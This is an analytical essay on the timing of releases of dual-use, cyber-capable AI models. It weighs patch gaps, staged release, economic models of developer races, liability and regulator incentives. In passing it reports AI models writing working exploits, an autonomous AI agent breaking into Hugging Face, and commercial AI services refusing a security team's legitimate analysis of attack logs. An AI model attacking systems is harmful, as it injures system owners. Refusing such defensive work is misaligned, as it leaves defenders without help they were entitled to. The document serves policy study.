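# When to release a dual-use AI model: developer incentives, regulator preferences and liability

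## What does it mean to time the release of a dual-use model?

A dual-use AI model can be used for both protection and harm. The usual example is a model that finds errors in software. The software's owner can use it to repair the errors, and a criminal can use it to break in. The developer has to choose when to release the model outside the company and who should get it first. The date matters because the harm the model does depends on conditions at the time, especially how many vulnerable systems their owners have already repaired. Much of the policy debate is about who should set the date, and whether the prospect of paying damages is enough to make a developer choose well.

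The term "dual-use" comes from outside AI and has no settled meaning. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues note in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) that US federal regulations apply it to items with both commercial and military uses, while other writers apply it to any technology with both beneficial and harmful uses. The second sense suits AI models better. The 2023 US executive order on AI defined dual-use models only by their dangers, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evasion of human control. O'Brien and colleagues would prefer a definition that also includes defensive uses. Including them matters for timing because the question of when to release a model arises only if the model can also do good.

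### Finding a flaw, repairing it and exploiting it

Suppose a model reads an operating system's source code and finds a zero-day flaw, an error that the system's maintainers do not know about. *Zero-Day Attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines the term as an attack that exploits "a previously unknown hardware, firmware, or software vulnerability".

To take advantage of a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code or a sequence of inputs that uses the flaw to do something the attacker wants, such as running their own program on someone else's machine. A defender needs a patch, a small change to the software that removes the flaw, and the owner of every affected machine has to install it. Other measures can reduce the danger in the meantime, but according to NIST's *patch management* (2016), patches are often the only fully effective solution.

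In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave first to selected partners, found a 27-year-old error in the networking code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker who sent the right packets could crash a machine remotely and repeatedly. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the whole search, about a thousand runs, at under $20,000. An attacker with the same model could have run the same search for the same amount. The model's ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for this work. Carlini and colleagues found that the improvements that help a model patch flaws also help it exploit them, so a developer cannot easily remove the harmful ability while keeping the useful one.

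Once a flaw is known, defending against it takes longer than exploiting it. Publishing a patch helps attackers for a while, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the error. An N-day flaw is one that is public but still unpatched on some machines, and the patch gap is the time those machines remain exposed. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested six Anthropic models on 18 security fixes for the Firefox browser. The median fix had taken 19 days to get from Mozilla's public code repository into a Firefox release. The strongest model wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour and had eight after roughly 12 hours. They also report that a Windows patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of the devices in a centrally managed fleet, with a forced restart on day 11.

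These tests somewhat overstate how easily an attacker could succeed. The Firefox exploits ran against the browser's JavaScript engine, not the full browser, and an attacker with a working exploit still has to find targets, deliver the code and avoid detection. But the gap between hours and days is wide enough to remain even after a large adjustment for these limits. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, adds that an attacker needs only one successful exploit, while a defender has to guard every way in.

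Carlini and colleagues still expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, as they did from fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until something breaks. Fuzzers also alarmed people when they were new, and they are now routinely used to secure open-source code. The worry is about the period before then, which a release date can shorten, lengthen or move.

### From internal use to open weights

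"Release" covers several different acts. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges them in six levels, from fully closed systems to fully open ones. Four positions on that range matter most for timing.

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Everything, including never releasing it |
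| Selected partners, on the developer's servers | Organisations the developer has chosen | Monitor use, end a partner's access, admit more partners |
| Public hosted service | Anyone who signs up | Monitor use, tighten filters, suspend accounts, withdraw the model |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Publish a newer version, which nobody has to adopt |

The last row, open weights, differs from the rows above it in how much control the developer keeps. A developer that hosts a model can limit how fast people use it, investigate abuse, update safeguards or shut the model down. With open weights, meaning model parameters that anyone can download, the developer loses each of those controls over every copy, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sets out. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its refusals. The release cannot be undone, according to *Open-Sourcing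 Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). Hosting sites can take the files down, which stops casual users, but a determined user can find a copy elsewhere, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

Open weights still have benefits. Outside researchers can study the model, users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and people with little money can adapt it to languages and trades that large companies neglect. The point about timing is only that a developer can release the weights later if it waits, but cannot withdraw them once they are published.

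Hosted releases are also less reversible than the table suggests. Withdrawing a service ends future use, but people keep what they have already taken from it. An exploit that an attacker wrote with the model in the first week still works after the developer closes the account. Models under restricted access can also leak, especially when partners hold the files themselves. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

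A developer can also move down the table in steps, giving successive groups of users access over time. This is called staged release. If the first group consists of defenders, the time before the public gets the model is called a defender-first window.

### GPT-2, an early release in stages

OpenAI tried a version of this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that continued a passage of text and usually needed a few tries to produce a good sample. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model on 14 February and said the company was withholding the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, because people might use it to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abuse. OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions at first, with 124 million parameters. It released a version with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. The Next Web's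 *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported the full model's release on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

The stages were mainly based on model size, with the public getting a weak model early and the strong one late. From May, a few partners in AI and security research had the larger versions. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) write in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the delay was meant to allow time to analyse risks between stages and for researchers and the public to adapt.

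Delaying the full release of GPT-2 gave OpenAI and its partners time to study the model. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the largest. Another partner, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest version's output, but judged that this was not accurate enough to rely on alone.

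So the time produced knowledge about the problem but no real fix. Meanwhile, by August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version, partly to show that withholding the weights was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, also thought the delay was too long by the standards of computer security, where researchers who find a flaw often wait only about a month before publishing it (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*).

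At the final release, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have prevented misuse, or the model may never have been dangerous enough to need a delay. OpenAI was also monitoring mostly public forums, and it acknowledged that states and sophisticated criminals were harder to detect.

### What waiting buys and what it costs

A developer that holds a model back can use the time to test it and to build safeguards, such as filters that detect requests for malicious code. However, Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger telling Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A developer that waited for proof of safety would therefore never release the model, so at some point it has to decide based on whether another month of testing is likely to reveal anything new.

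Delaying release can also give the owners of vulnerable systems time to patch them, which is probably the largest benefit of delay for a cyber-capable model. The size of that benefit depends on how easy the vulnerability is to repair. Shevlane and Dafoe explain why software is a favourable case: programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Repair is harder in other fields. Researchers have failed to develop vaccines for some viruses, and when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, airports had no cheap defence against drones. Where no repair exists, a delay postpones the harm without reducing it much, although postponement has some value too.

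During a delay, defenders also need to be able to use the model or see what it has found. Otherwise, they cannot patch the flaws that only the model can find. This is the case for a defender-first window over a plain delay. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests research on classifiers that would give authorised users access to cyber capabilities that are blocked for everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues propose sharing information instead of, or alongside, access. A government clearinghouse would receive early reports of dangerous capabilities and pass them to the agencies and companies able to respond, before the public hears of them.

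Delaying release also has drawbacks. The developer loses revenue for as long as the model stays off the market, which is a significant loss when a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The public loses the model's benefits during that time, and most of those may have nothing to do with security. Defenders outside the chosen group go without the tool, and Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad restrictions can slow the spread of defensive technology and so weaken the security they were meant to protect. Waiting may also do less good if attackers turn to an open-weight substitute, a possibility that *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) considers.

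### Who bears the harm, and when the law acts

A developer that delays a release loses revenue, while the harm that the delay prevents would mostly have fallen on others, such as a hospital whose records an attacker encrypts with the help of a model the hospital never bought. Harm to people other than the developer and its customers is called external harm. A developer that considers only its own finances has no reason to count it.

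The law can make the developer take this harm into account in two ways. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. The hospital sues, and if it wins, the developer pays. This can affect the release date, because a developer that expects to pay for attacks has a reason to wait until fewer systems are open to them. Regulation applies before any harm happens. A government might require a minimum wait, prescribe that defenders get access first, or have an outside body examine the model before wider release. Seger and colleagues list liability law alongside licensing requirements and fines as ways for governments to enforce safe practice. Although a company pays a fine after breaking a release rule, the fine belongs with regulation because the company owes it whether or not anyone was hurt.

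Liability and regulation require different knowledge. Under liability, no official has to work out the right release date, because the developer, who knows the model best, decides with its own money at stake. But a court must later be able to trace the harm to a particular model and decide that its developer is responsible. This can be very hard with open weights because, as Bengio and colleagues note, it is unclear who should be held responsible for harm when someone else has modified the model. Regulation doesn't require the victim to sue, and it can prevent harm that no payment could repair. But an official has to judge the danger before it is evident, usually with less information than the developer has.

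The developer, the regulator and society can each have a different preferred release date. The developer's date leaves the company best off after subtracting the damages it expects to pay. The regulator's date reflects its legal mandate and the mistakes for which it will have to answer. Society's date maximises total benefit minus total harm, regardless of who receives them. This last date is a benchmark that no party has the job of choosing. The regulator comes closest to having that job, but its own incentives can lead it to prefer a different date, as the developer's can.

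## Why might a developer's preferred release date differ from society's?

A developer gives up some of its own gains when it delays a release, while the delay mostly protects other people, which is a reason to expect early releases. But the developer also receives only part of an AI model's benefits, so it loses less by waiting than society does. A small economic model shows how these two effects combine, using illustrative numbers that do not describe any real AI system.

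### Two dates from one calculation

Suppose a developer can release an AI model to the public once, T months from now. The release brings a total benefit B to society, including the developer. It also brings an expected harm H(T), the damage from possible attacks weighted by their likelihood. A later release does less harm because the owners of vulnerable systems have time to patch them. Expected harm is H0 for an immediate release and falls exponentially with delay at a rate k, so H(T) = H0·e^(−kT).

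Waiting also reduces the value of the whole release at a rate r, so release at T is worth e^(−rT)(B − H(T)) to society and e^(−rT)(Π − χH(T)) to the developer. Here Π is the developer's profit before damages and χ is the internalised share, the fraction of expected external harm that the developer expects to pay for. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* likewise describes a private laboratory as maximising profit minus χ times the harm.

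| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| B | Benefit to everyone | 100 |
| Π | Developer's profit | 30 |
| H0 | Expected harm of releasing today | 80 |
| r | Rate at which waiting reduces value | 0.10 a month |
| k | Rate at which preparation reduces harm | 0.15 a month |
| χ | Share of harm the developer pays for | 0.10 |

With a discount rate r of 0.10 a month, a release a year from now is worth only 30% of the same release today. This rate is much higher than ordinary interest rates, and it makes sense only because newer AI models quickly make older ones obsolete.

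Society prefers to release when waiting a little longer would no longer increase the net benefit. Waiting loses r(B − H) a month by postponing the net benefit, and gains kH a month because harm is falling. At the start the loss is 2 a month and the gain is 12, so waiting is worthwhile. The two are equal when H = rB/(r + k), which is 40 with these numbers. Harm takes about 4.6 months to halve to that level.

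The developer makes the same comparison with its own stakes and releases once harm H has fallen to rΠ/(χ(r + k)), which is 120. Harm starts at 80, already below that threshold, so the developer releases at once. Waiting a month would cost it about 2.2 in postponed profit and save it about 1.2 in damages.

Delaying release by 4.6 months lowers its value to the developer from 22 to 16.4 but raises its value to society, which includes the developer, from 20 to 37.8. The developer therefore loses 5.6 while everyone else gains 23.4. The others would pay the developer to wait if they could organise, but the future victims of an attack do not know that they will be victims.

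The developer's preferred date depends on its share of the harm relative to its share of the benefit. A company that collected all of the benefit and paid for 10% of the harm would want to release even earlier than the developer in this example. The developer's date would match society's if it paid for 30% of the harm, because it receives 30% of the benefit.

Society's preferred date also depends on k, the rate at which defenders prepare. If k falls below 0.025 a month, immediate release is best for society too, because almost nobody is patching and a delay only postpones the benefits. If k rises to 0.5, a delay of about 3.1 months is enough. Delaying release without giving defenders early access may leave k close to zero if they need the model itself to find the flaws.

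### A rival raises the cost of waiting

So far the developer has had the market to itself. Now suppose a rival may release first in any month and take the developer's customers, and let c be the rate at which this happens. The developer's profit then loses value at rate r + c instead of r, and the developer releases when H = (r + c)Π/(χ(r + c + k)).

Suppose the developer pays for 30% of the harm and would otherwise wait 4.6 months, the right delay. If c is 0.20 a month, it waits only 1.2 months, and if c is 0.50, it releases at once. Society's preferred date should barely change, because customers who switch to a rival still get a useful product and most of the lost profit goes to another company.

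This version treats the rival's behaviour as a fixed risk. But the rival is also deciding when to release and has the same worry, so each company's date depends on what it expects the other to do.

### The preemption game

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, analyses this situation as a preemption game, in which each player wants to act just before the other. The method comes from 1985 work by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole on firms adopting new technology. Qi calls the paper preliminary, and some of its conclusions need correcting, but the central mechanism is sound.

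Two firms start developing AI models at the same time. The longer a firm works on its model, the better the model gets, with diminishing returns, and a better model does less harm. The firm that releases first gets a fixed share of the market, larger than half, and the other gets the rest. If they release together, they split the market equally. In the worked example, quality rises from 0 towards 1 and the first firm to release gets 70% of the market. Time is in arbitrary units, so dates are meaningful only relative to each other.

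A firm with no rival would release at time 2.40, when further improvement no longer makes up for the delay. The whole market is then worth about 0.72, so two firms that both wait until 2.40 get 0.36 each. But either firm could release a moment earlier, take 70% of the market and earn 0.50, leaving the other with 0.21. Each firm can anticipate this and would rather release first, so the release date keeps getting earlier.

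In the example, the race to release first stops at 0.38. A product released then is so poor that 70% of the market is worth only 0.21, the same as a firm would earn by letting its rival go first and releasing a much better product at 2.40. Society's preferred date is 2.64.

Most of the gap therefore comes from the race. A firm that ignored harm but had no rival would release at 2.40, fairly close to society's 2.64. The race's share of the gap depends on the example, where harm is already small by the time a firm without a rival wants to release. In the two-date calculation above, a developer with no rival still released 4.6 months too soon.

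Qi concludes that both firms release at 0.38, but the payoffs do not support this. If both released then, each would get half the market, worth 0.15, but either could earn 0.21 by waiting. In the outcome consistent with these payoffs, one firm releases at 0.38 and the other at 2.40. The first release is still much too early, but the theory gives no reason to expect rivals to release at the same time.

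The assumption that better models are safer also limits how well the game applies to dual-use models. It is reasonable for harms such as false answers or weak safeguards, which more work can reduce, but not for the ability to find software flaws, where a better model is a better tool for attackers too. For a dual-use model, the time before release therefore has to represent time spent on testing, safeguards and patching after the model already has the underlying capability.

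### How much depends on being first

Qi does not estimate the 70% share from data. Solving the same equation for other shares shows how sensitive the date is.

| First firm's share of the market | Date of first release |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.40 |
| 51% | 1.67 |
| 55% | 1.05 |
| 60% | 0.72 |
| 70% | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.08 |

The race does not need a large prize. Even a 51% share brings the first release forward by almost a third.

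The race to release early depends on a firm being able to win extra market share with a tiny lead and then keep it. In the game, releasing an instant earlier secures the entire extra share. The second firm gets only 30% of the market, even though its product has a quality of 0.91 at release, compared with 0.32 for the first firm's product at its own release. That is hard to believe where customers can switch in an afternoon, but more plausible where businesses have built their own software around one supplier's model. Qi predicts earlier releases in such markets. If a company needed a lead of several weeks to win lasting customers, it would gain little by beating a rival by a day, and the race would be milder.

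The claim that more competitors make matters worse also depends on an assumption about market shares. Qi keeps the first firm's share fixed and divides the rest among the others. Each extra firm makes coming second less attractive, so the first release moves from 0.38 with two firms to about 0.17 with three and 0.08 with five. Qi calls this the "concentration paradox" because it implies that antitrust authorities could make AI less safe by promoting competition.

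But new entrants would probably take customers from the leader too. If the leader always had 70 customers for every 30 that each follower had, the date would stay at 0.38 however many firms there were. The number of firms affects the date only if it changes the advantage of being first, so I would not base competition policy on this result.

### Four ways to slow the race

Qi then compares four interventions. The table gives the results for three of them in the worked example. The welfare figures assume that both firms release on the date shown, so they probably exaggerate how bad the outcome is without intervention.

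| Intervention | Release date | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | −0.59 |
| Tax based on harm | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Credible voluntary commitment | 2.40 | 0.70 |
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 0.71 |

A minimum standard works best because a firm cannot win by releasing early if nobody may release below the standard. But the regulator has to know where to set it, and setting it too high delays release too much. Qi notes that European standards bodies have repeatedly missed their own deadlines for writing technical standards under the EU's AI Act. If nobody can define a standard precisely, it may delay release for an unknown length of time.

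The tax charges a firm more the more harm its model does, and it closes 54% of the welfare gap. It makes early release less profitable but doesn't remove the reward for releasing first, so firms still release before society's preferred date. Liability would have the same limitation if firms were competing this hard to release first.

Voluntary commitments can help because each firm would earn 0.36 if both waited until 2.40, against 0.21 in the race. But either firm could earn 0.50 by breaking the promise while the other kept it, so the commitment has to be visible and breaking it has to carry a penalty.

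The fourth intervention is a mandatory waiting period, and Qi claims that any such period makes things worse. A firm announces a finished model, stops improving it, and waits a fixed time before release. To keep their place in the race, firms supposedly announce earlier by the length of the wait, so the public gets a worse model on the same date.

This does not follow from the equations. The waiting period delays revenue equally for the firm that announces first and the firm that announces second, so it cancels out when a firm compares the two positions. Firms should therefore still announce at 0.38. In this game, a waiting period only postpones the release, without speeding up development or improving the model.

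The usefulness of a delay during which the model is frozen depends on what people outside the firm do in the meantime. Qi assumes that harm depends only on the model's quality, so nothing outsiders do to prepare can reduce it. If system owners are patching, as in the two-date calculation, a delay reduces harm even though the model doesn't change. Qi also accepts that waiting periods would improve quality if firms could keep working during them. The paper therefore gives little reason to reject a fixed delay for a cyber-capable model.

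### Competition and the study of harm

Developers also choose how much effort to spend finding out what their products could do. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides its resources between building a product and investigating the product's harms. In the model, investigation makes the product less likely to succeed, but the firm may still investigate because a regulator might otherwise ban a product whose harm is unknown.

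When two firms compete for the same market, each investigates less than a firm with no competitor would, because its rival might pull ahead in the meantime. But two firms are now looking, and in the theoretical model their findings are public, so the chance that at least one of them discovers the harm can go up.

In Figueroa and colleagues' numerical example, a firm alone has a 47.5% chance of discovering the harm. With two firms, the result depends on how much luck affects who wins the market. When luck matters little, neither firm investigates. With a moderate amount of luck, each firm has an 18% chance and the combined chance is 33%, well below the single firm's. The combined chance exceeds 47.5% only when luck matters a great deal. In the first such case they report, each firm has a 29% chance and the combined chance is 50%.

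That setting is fairly extreme, because the typical swing from luck is 1.75 times as large as the advantage a firm would gain by moving all its resources from investigation to the product. If the leading AI companies believe that a few more engineers or a few more weeks can decide who wins, they are in the part of the example where competition reduces the total.

This result, like that of the preemption game, depends on how reliably a small lead wins the market. In the preemption game, a small lead always wins. This result also depends on findings being public. Figueroa and colleagues point out that firms might conceal what they learn, in which case two companies could each do less work and leave the public knowing less than before.

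### Have rivals shortened testing in practice?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that AI companies take their rivals into account when they set safety requirements. It is harder to show that a rival's release led a company to cut a particular test short.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for handling models that could cause severe harm. It bars OpenAI from deploying a model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. But if another developer releases such a system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself.

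OpenAI attaches conditions to this. It must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival's release has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision the day after OpenAI published it.

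The provision covers safeguards rather than release dates, but a company can usually meet a weaker requirement sooner. A reasonable argument for the provision is that guarding a second tool achieves less if criminals already have an unguarded one that is just as good. In the two-date calculation, society releases the model once harm has fallen to 40% of the benefit. A rival's earlier release reduces the additional harm of a second model, but also its additional benefit, since users already have something similar. If both fall in proportion, society's date does not change. The argument therefore justifies an earlier release only when the rival's model has removed a larger share of the additional harm than of the additional benefit.

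OpenAI would make that judgment about itself, with revenue at stake. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides and can do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision. The condition that OpenAI remain more protective than the rival limits how far it could relax its safeguards, but that limit depends on how careful the least careful developer is.

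*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI was still using the existing version on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time.

Testing may also have become shorter. The Decoder mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly cut the time for safety reviews since GPT-4 (2023). When OpenAI announced the 2025 framework, it said it had built automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases. It attributed the faster pace to advances in reasoning, which let it improve models without always starting a major new training run. Automation could make testing quicker without making it worse, so a shorter review is only weak evidence of pressure from rivals.

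Statements by the companies give more direct evidence of competitive pressure. Qi recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in December 2025 after Google's Gemini model overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and moved staff and resources to respond. Industry sources said employees asked for more time before releases and were refused. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development or delay releases when its safety measures lagged behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, reasoned almost exactly like a player in the preemption game, saying that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors carried on.

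Qi also cites the release of the four leading models between 12 and 24 November 2025 as confirmation of the theory. I find this unconvincing because companies that buy similar chips and start training at similar times would release at similar times anyway, and because the second firm waits in the corrected version of the game.

OpenAI paused part of its training in August 2026, despite the competition. It also required a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which Constantin reports adds about 20% to the computing power they need. A rival that skipped the monitoring would not need that extra computing power. Altman told staff that OpenAI might slow down and try to coordinate with other companies, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. The article adds that an industry-wide agreement could conflict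 with antitrust law. A company that expected to gain from the race would have little reason to ask its competitors to slow down. This fits the result that firms can all prefer a slower pace and still be unable to reach it by acting separately.

### Withholding for too long

A developer can also release too late. This is most likely when it has no close rival and can make good money from a limited group of customers.

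*Who Does Withholding Delay?* explains that restricting access to a model protects the developer's subscription revenue, keeps users dependent on the developer, supplies it with usage data, and gives it control over products that others build on the model. The developer gets these benefits whether or not the restriction gives anyone time to patch, and it has no financial reason to count the protection that defenders without access would have produced.

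That protection can be worth much more than those defenders would pay for it. Suppose a volunteer maintains free software that thousands of hospitals and banks use, and uses the model to find and repair a serious flaw. Every one of those hospitals and banks becomes safer, but the developer earns at most the price of one cheap subscription. A developer that chose its customers by revenue would leave the volunteer out.

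With a small change to the two-date calculation, the developer never releases the model publicly. Suppose it can sell restricted access for 4 a month until public release, and that these sales cause no harm and are also worth 4 a month to society. The developer's profit from public release is still 30, so postponing it costs only 3 a month. Every month, the developer earns more by waiting than it loses.

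Society would also accept a longer wait than before, since the restricted sales are worth something, but it would want a public release after about 8 months, when most of the danger has passed. Releasing the model then is worth about 56 to society in total, compared with 40 if it stays restricted forever. Making the developer pay for more of the harm would not help here, because it would give the developer another reason to keep the model restricted, which it already prefers.

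This also means that an outsider cannot judge a developer's motives from the length of a delay. A careful developer and a profitable monopolist might both restrict a cyber-capable model for the first few months and give security as the reason. Their behavior should differ once the owners of affected systems have installed patches, because the careful developer then has less reason to keep defenders out, while the monopolist still wants to protect its revenue.

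There is no well-documented case of an AI developer prolonging a restriction mainly for money while citing safety. But there is evidence that restrictions can hinder defenders. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its security team tried to use commercial AI services to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* reports that the services refused because the records contained real attack commands, which their safeguards treated as offensive. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model run on its own machines.

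Those refusals came from safety filters, so they are not evidence that anyone was protecting revenue. But a provider can easily overlook the harm they caused, because it lost perhaps a few dollars in usage fees while the defender lost time during a live attack. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the filters and having a vetted alternative ready for work that hosted models refuse.

Whether a company releases a model too early or too late for society depends partly on how it makes money. A company that sells access to a hosted model has a reason to keep the weights private. A company that earns its money elsewhere may want to give the weights away, because a free model can weaken a competitor's product, attract other developers or become a technical standard. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* argues that this incentive can lead to too much openness when the harm from misuse falls on strangers.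 Qi uses the same reasoning to explain why Meta published the weights of its Llama models while it was behind OpenAI and Google. Meta could benefit through advertising and its other products even if the model itself earned nothing.

A company's incentives can lead it to release a model's hosted service too early and the same model's weights too late. Competition may push it to open the service to the public before defenders are ready. Years later, when the model is no longer dangerous by the standards of the day, it may still be keeping the weights from researchers and small organisations that could use them.

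## What release date do regulators prefer, and why might it differ from society's?

If developers release AI models at the wrong time, letting a regulator set the date helps only as far as the regulator wants what society wants. Its legal mandate and fear of blame can both lead it to prefer a different date from society's, as can being part of a government that may want the technology for its own purposes. Some of these influences favour a later release and others an earlier one.

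### A regulator that leaves out profits

Figueroa and colleagues model a regulator that puts consumers ahead of firms. Many real agencies have a similar mandate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, is meant to protect public health rather than maximise the combined gains of patients and drug companies.

In the model, a product gives consumers a benefit V, earns the firm a profit π and causes harm h. Society should allow the product if h is less than V + π, but the regulator, left to itself, allows it only if h is less than V. In the numerical example, V and π are both 1, so a product with a harm of 1.5 is worth having because the total benefit is 2, but the regulator would ban it.

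Their regulator decides whether a product already on the market may stay there, so the model does not produce a release date. But a regulator with the same bias would delay release. In the two-date calculation, release brings a benefit of 100, of which 30 is the developer's profit. A regulator that ignored the profit would wait 7 months, until harm had fallen to 28, instead of releasing at the best date of 4.6 months, when harm is 40. Release would then be worth 35.8 to society, compared with 37.8 at the best date and 20 if the developer released at once. With these numbers, society loses much less from the regulator's excess caution than from the developer's haste.

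Fines can correct the bias by giving the regulator a stake in the firm's profit. A fine transfers money from the firm to consumers, which the regulator counts as a gain. If the harm is 1.5, a fine of at least 0.5 makes the regulator willing to allow the product.

However, the regulator can only fine a firm for harm it can prove. When nobody knows the harm, the right rules depend on how much harm to expect:

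- If expected harm is below V, the regulator allows the product anyway. It still investigates too much, because it gains from fines and ignores the profit that a ban would destroy, so the law should cap its investigation budget.
- If expected harm is between V and V + π, the regulator would ban a product that society should allow. The law should also forbid bans without proof of harm.
- If expected harm is above V + π, a ban is right until someone shows that the product is safe enough. The regulator needs the power to ban without proof. It now investigates too little, because it ignores the profit from clearing a safe product, and only a fine equal to the whole profit fully corrects this.

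These rules lead the regulator to act efficiently, but they also remove the firm's reason to look for harm. If an unproven product stays on the market, evidence of harm can only bring the firm a fine. If it faces a ban instead, the firm could avoid the ban by showing that the harm is tolerable, but the fine would then take all the profit.

Getting firms to investigate therefore means accepting some bad decisions by the regulator. In one of Figueroa and colleagues' examples, expected harm is 1.49 and the firm should ideally spend 40% of its resources on investigation. Under the best available rules, it spends nothing, because the losses from the bad decisions needed to motivate it would outweigh the benefits of investigating. When expected harm is 1.65, those decisions become worthwhile. The regulator bans unproven products, even though society would allow them, and keeps fines below profits.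 The firm then spends 38% of its resources on investigation to avoid the ban.

For an AI developer, this means a test showing that its model can break into power stations may mainly give a regulator evidence. The problem might be smaller if the law punished developers for failing to test instead of for the harm a test reveals, but Figueroa and colleagues consider only fines, budgets and bans. Their regulator also acts only after a product reaches the market, which is too late to recall open weights.

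### Blame for harm and blame for delay

Regulators also have to consider their own reputations. A regulator that approves a harmful product can expect press coverage and a legislative inquiry, but it usually hears little about delaying a useful one, because the people who would have benefited rarely know it. *Drug Kingpin*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes this imbalance at the FDA, where approving a harmful product can end a career and a delay is "usually a nonevent".

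*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, from a website critical of the agency, repeats a former reviewer's story about a supervisor who agreed that a drug was safe and effective but would not sign the approval because he or she worried about how a quick decision would look if anything went wrong. One anecdote from a critic is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows how the incentive works.

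In the two-date calculation, a regulator that weighs each unit of harm twice as heavily as each unit of benefit would wait 9.2 months, until harm had fallen to 20. Release would then be worth about 32 to society.

*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) treats drug approval as a stopping problem, in which the regulator watches trial results arrive and decides when it has seen enough. Each result reflects both the drug's real danger and chance. The regulator cares about its reputation for protecting the public and regards approval as hard to reverse. Waiting brings information, though less with each additional month. The regulator therefore keeps waiting even after a drug's benefits appear to exceed its dangers, until the difference also exceeds the value of learning more.

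Society also benefits from some of that waiting, because it provides more information before an irreversible decision. The wait becomes too long when the agency gives more weight to its reputation than to the patients who go without the drug.

Carpenter's regulator also faces pressure to approve sooner. Organised patients, such as people with AIDS, can make delay politically damaging, and so can deadlines. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine, for *Prescription for Error?* (2008), that the main consequence for the FDA of missing a deadline is criticism from investors, analysts and patient groups. In the model behind these remarks, doubling the penalty for a missed deadline could at least quadruple the error. On WNYC Studios' *The Life and Times of the FDA*, Carpenter said the agency's decisions had generally become faster over 50 years, partly because of computers, more staff and changed rules.

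A regulator isn't always too slow. Its speed depends partly on who complains and partly on how well it knows the firm. In Carpenter's model, firms that submit many products get faster approvals even if their safety record is below average, because the regulator is less uncertain about them. Similarly, an AI regulator that had already examined ten models from one laboratory might clear the eleventh in days but take months over a newcomer's first. Familiarity alone could explain the difference, though outsiders might take it as proof of regulatory capture, meaning that the laboratory had bent the rules in its own favour.

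The FDA's record of errors also depends on what companies submit, as Carpenter and Ting (2007) point out. Companies sometimes abandon a promising drug because they expect the FDA to reject it, and Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that the news rarely covers these cases. A count of late approvals would leave out these drugs, just as it would leave out an AI model that a developer never submitted for review.

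The analogy between drugs and AI models is good in one respect. A hospital attack with a newly approved model would make headlines, while nobody would report that a volunteer had failed to find a flaw because the model was still under review. In other ways it is weaker:

- Doctors can often connect an injury to a drug, but investigators may never learn which model an attacker used. A regulator may therefore escape blame for a bad approval more easily than the FDA would.
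- Delaying a drug doesn't make it less poisonous, whereas delaying a cyber-capable model can reduce the harm if owners use the time to patch.
- A patient generally cannot get a close copy of an unapproved drug from another supplier. If attackers can download a comparable AI model, the public may blame the regulator for having kept defenders waiting.

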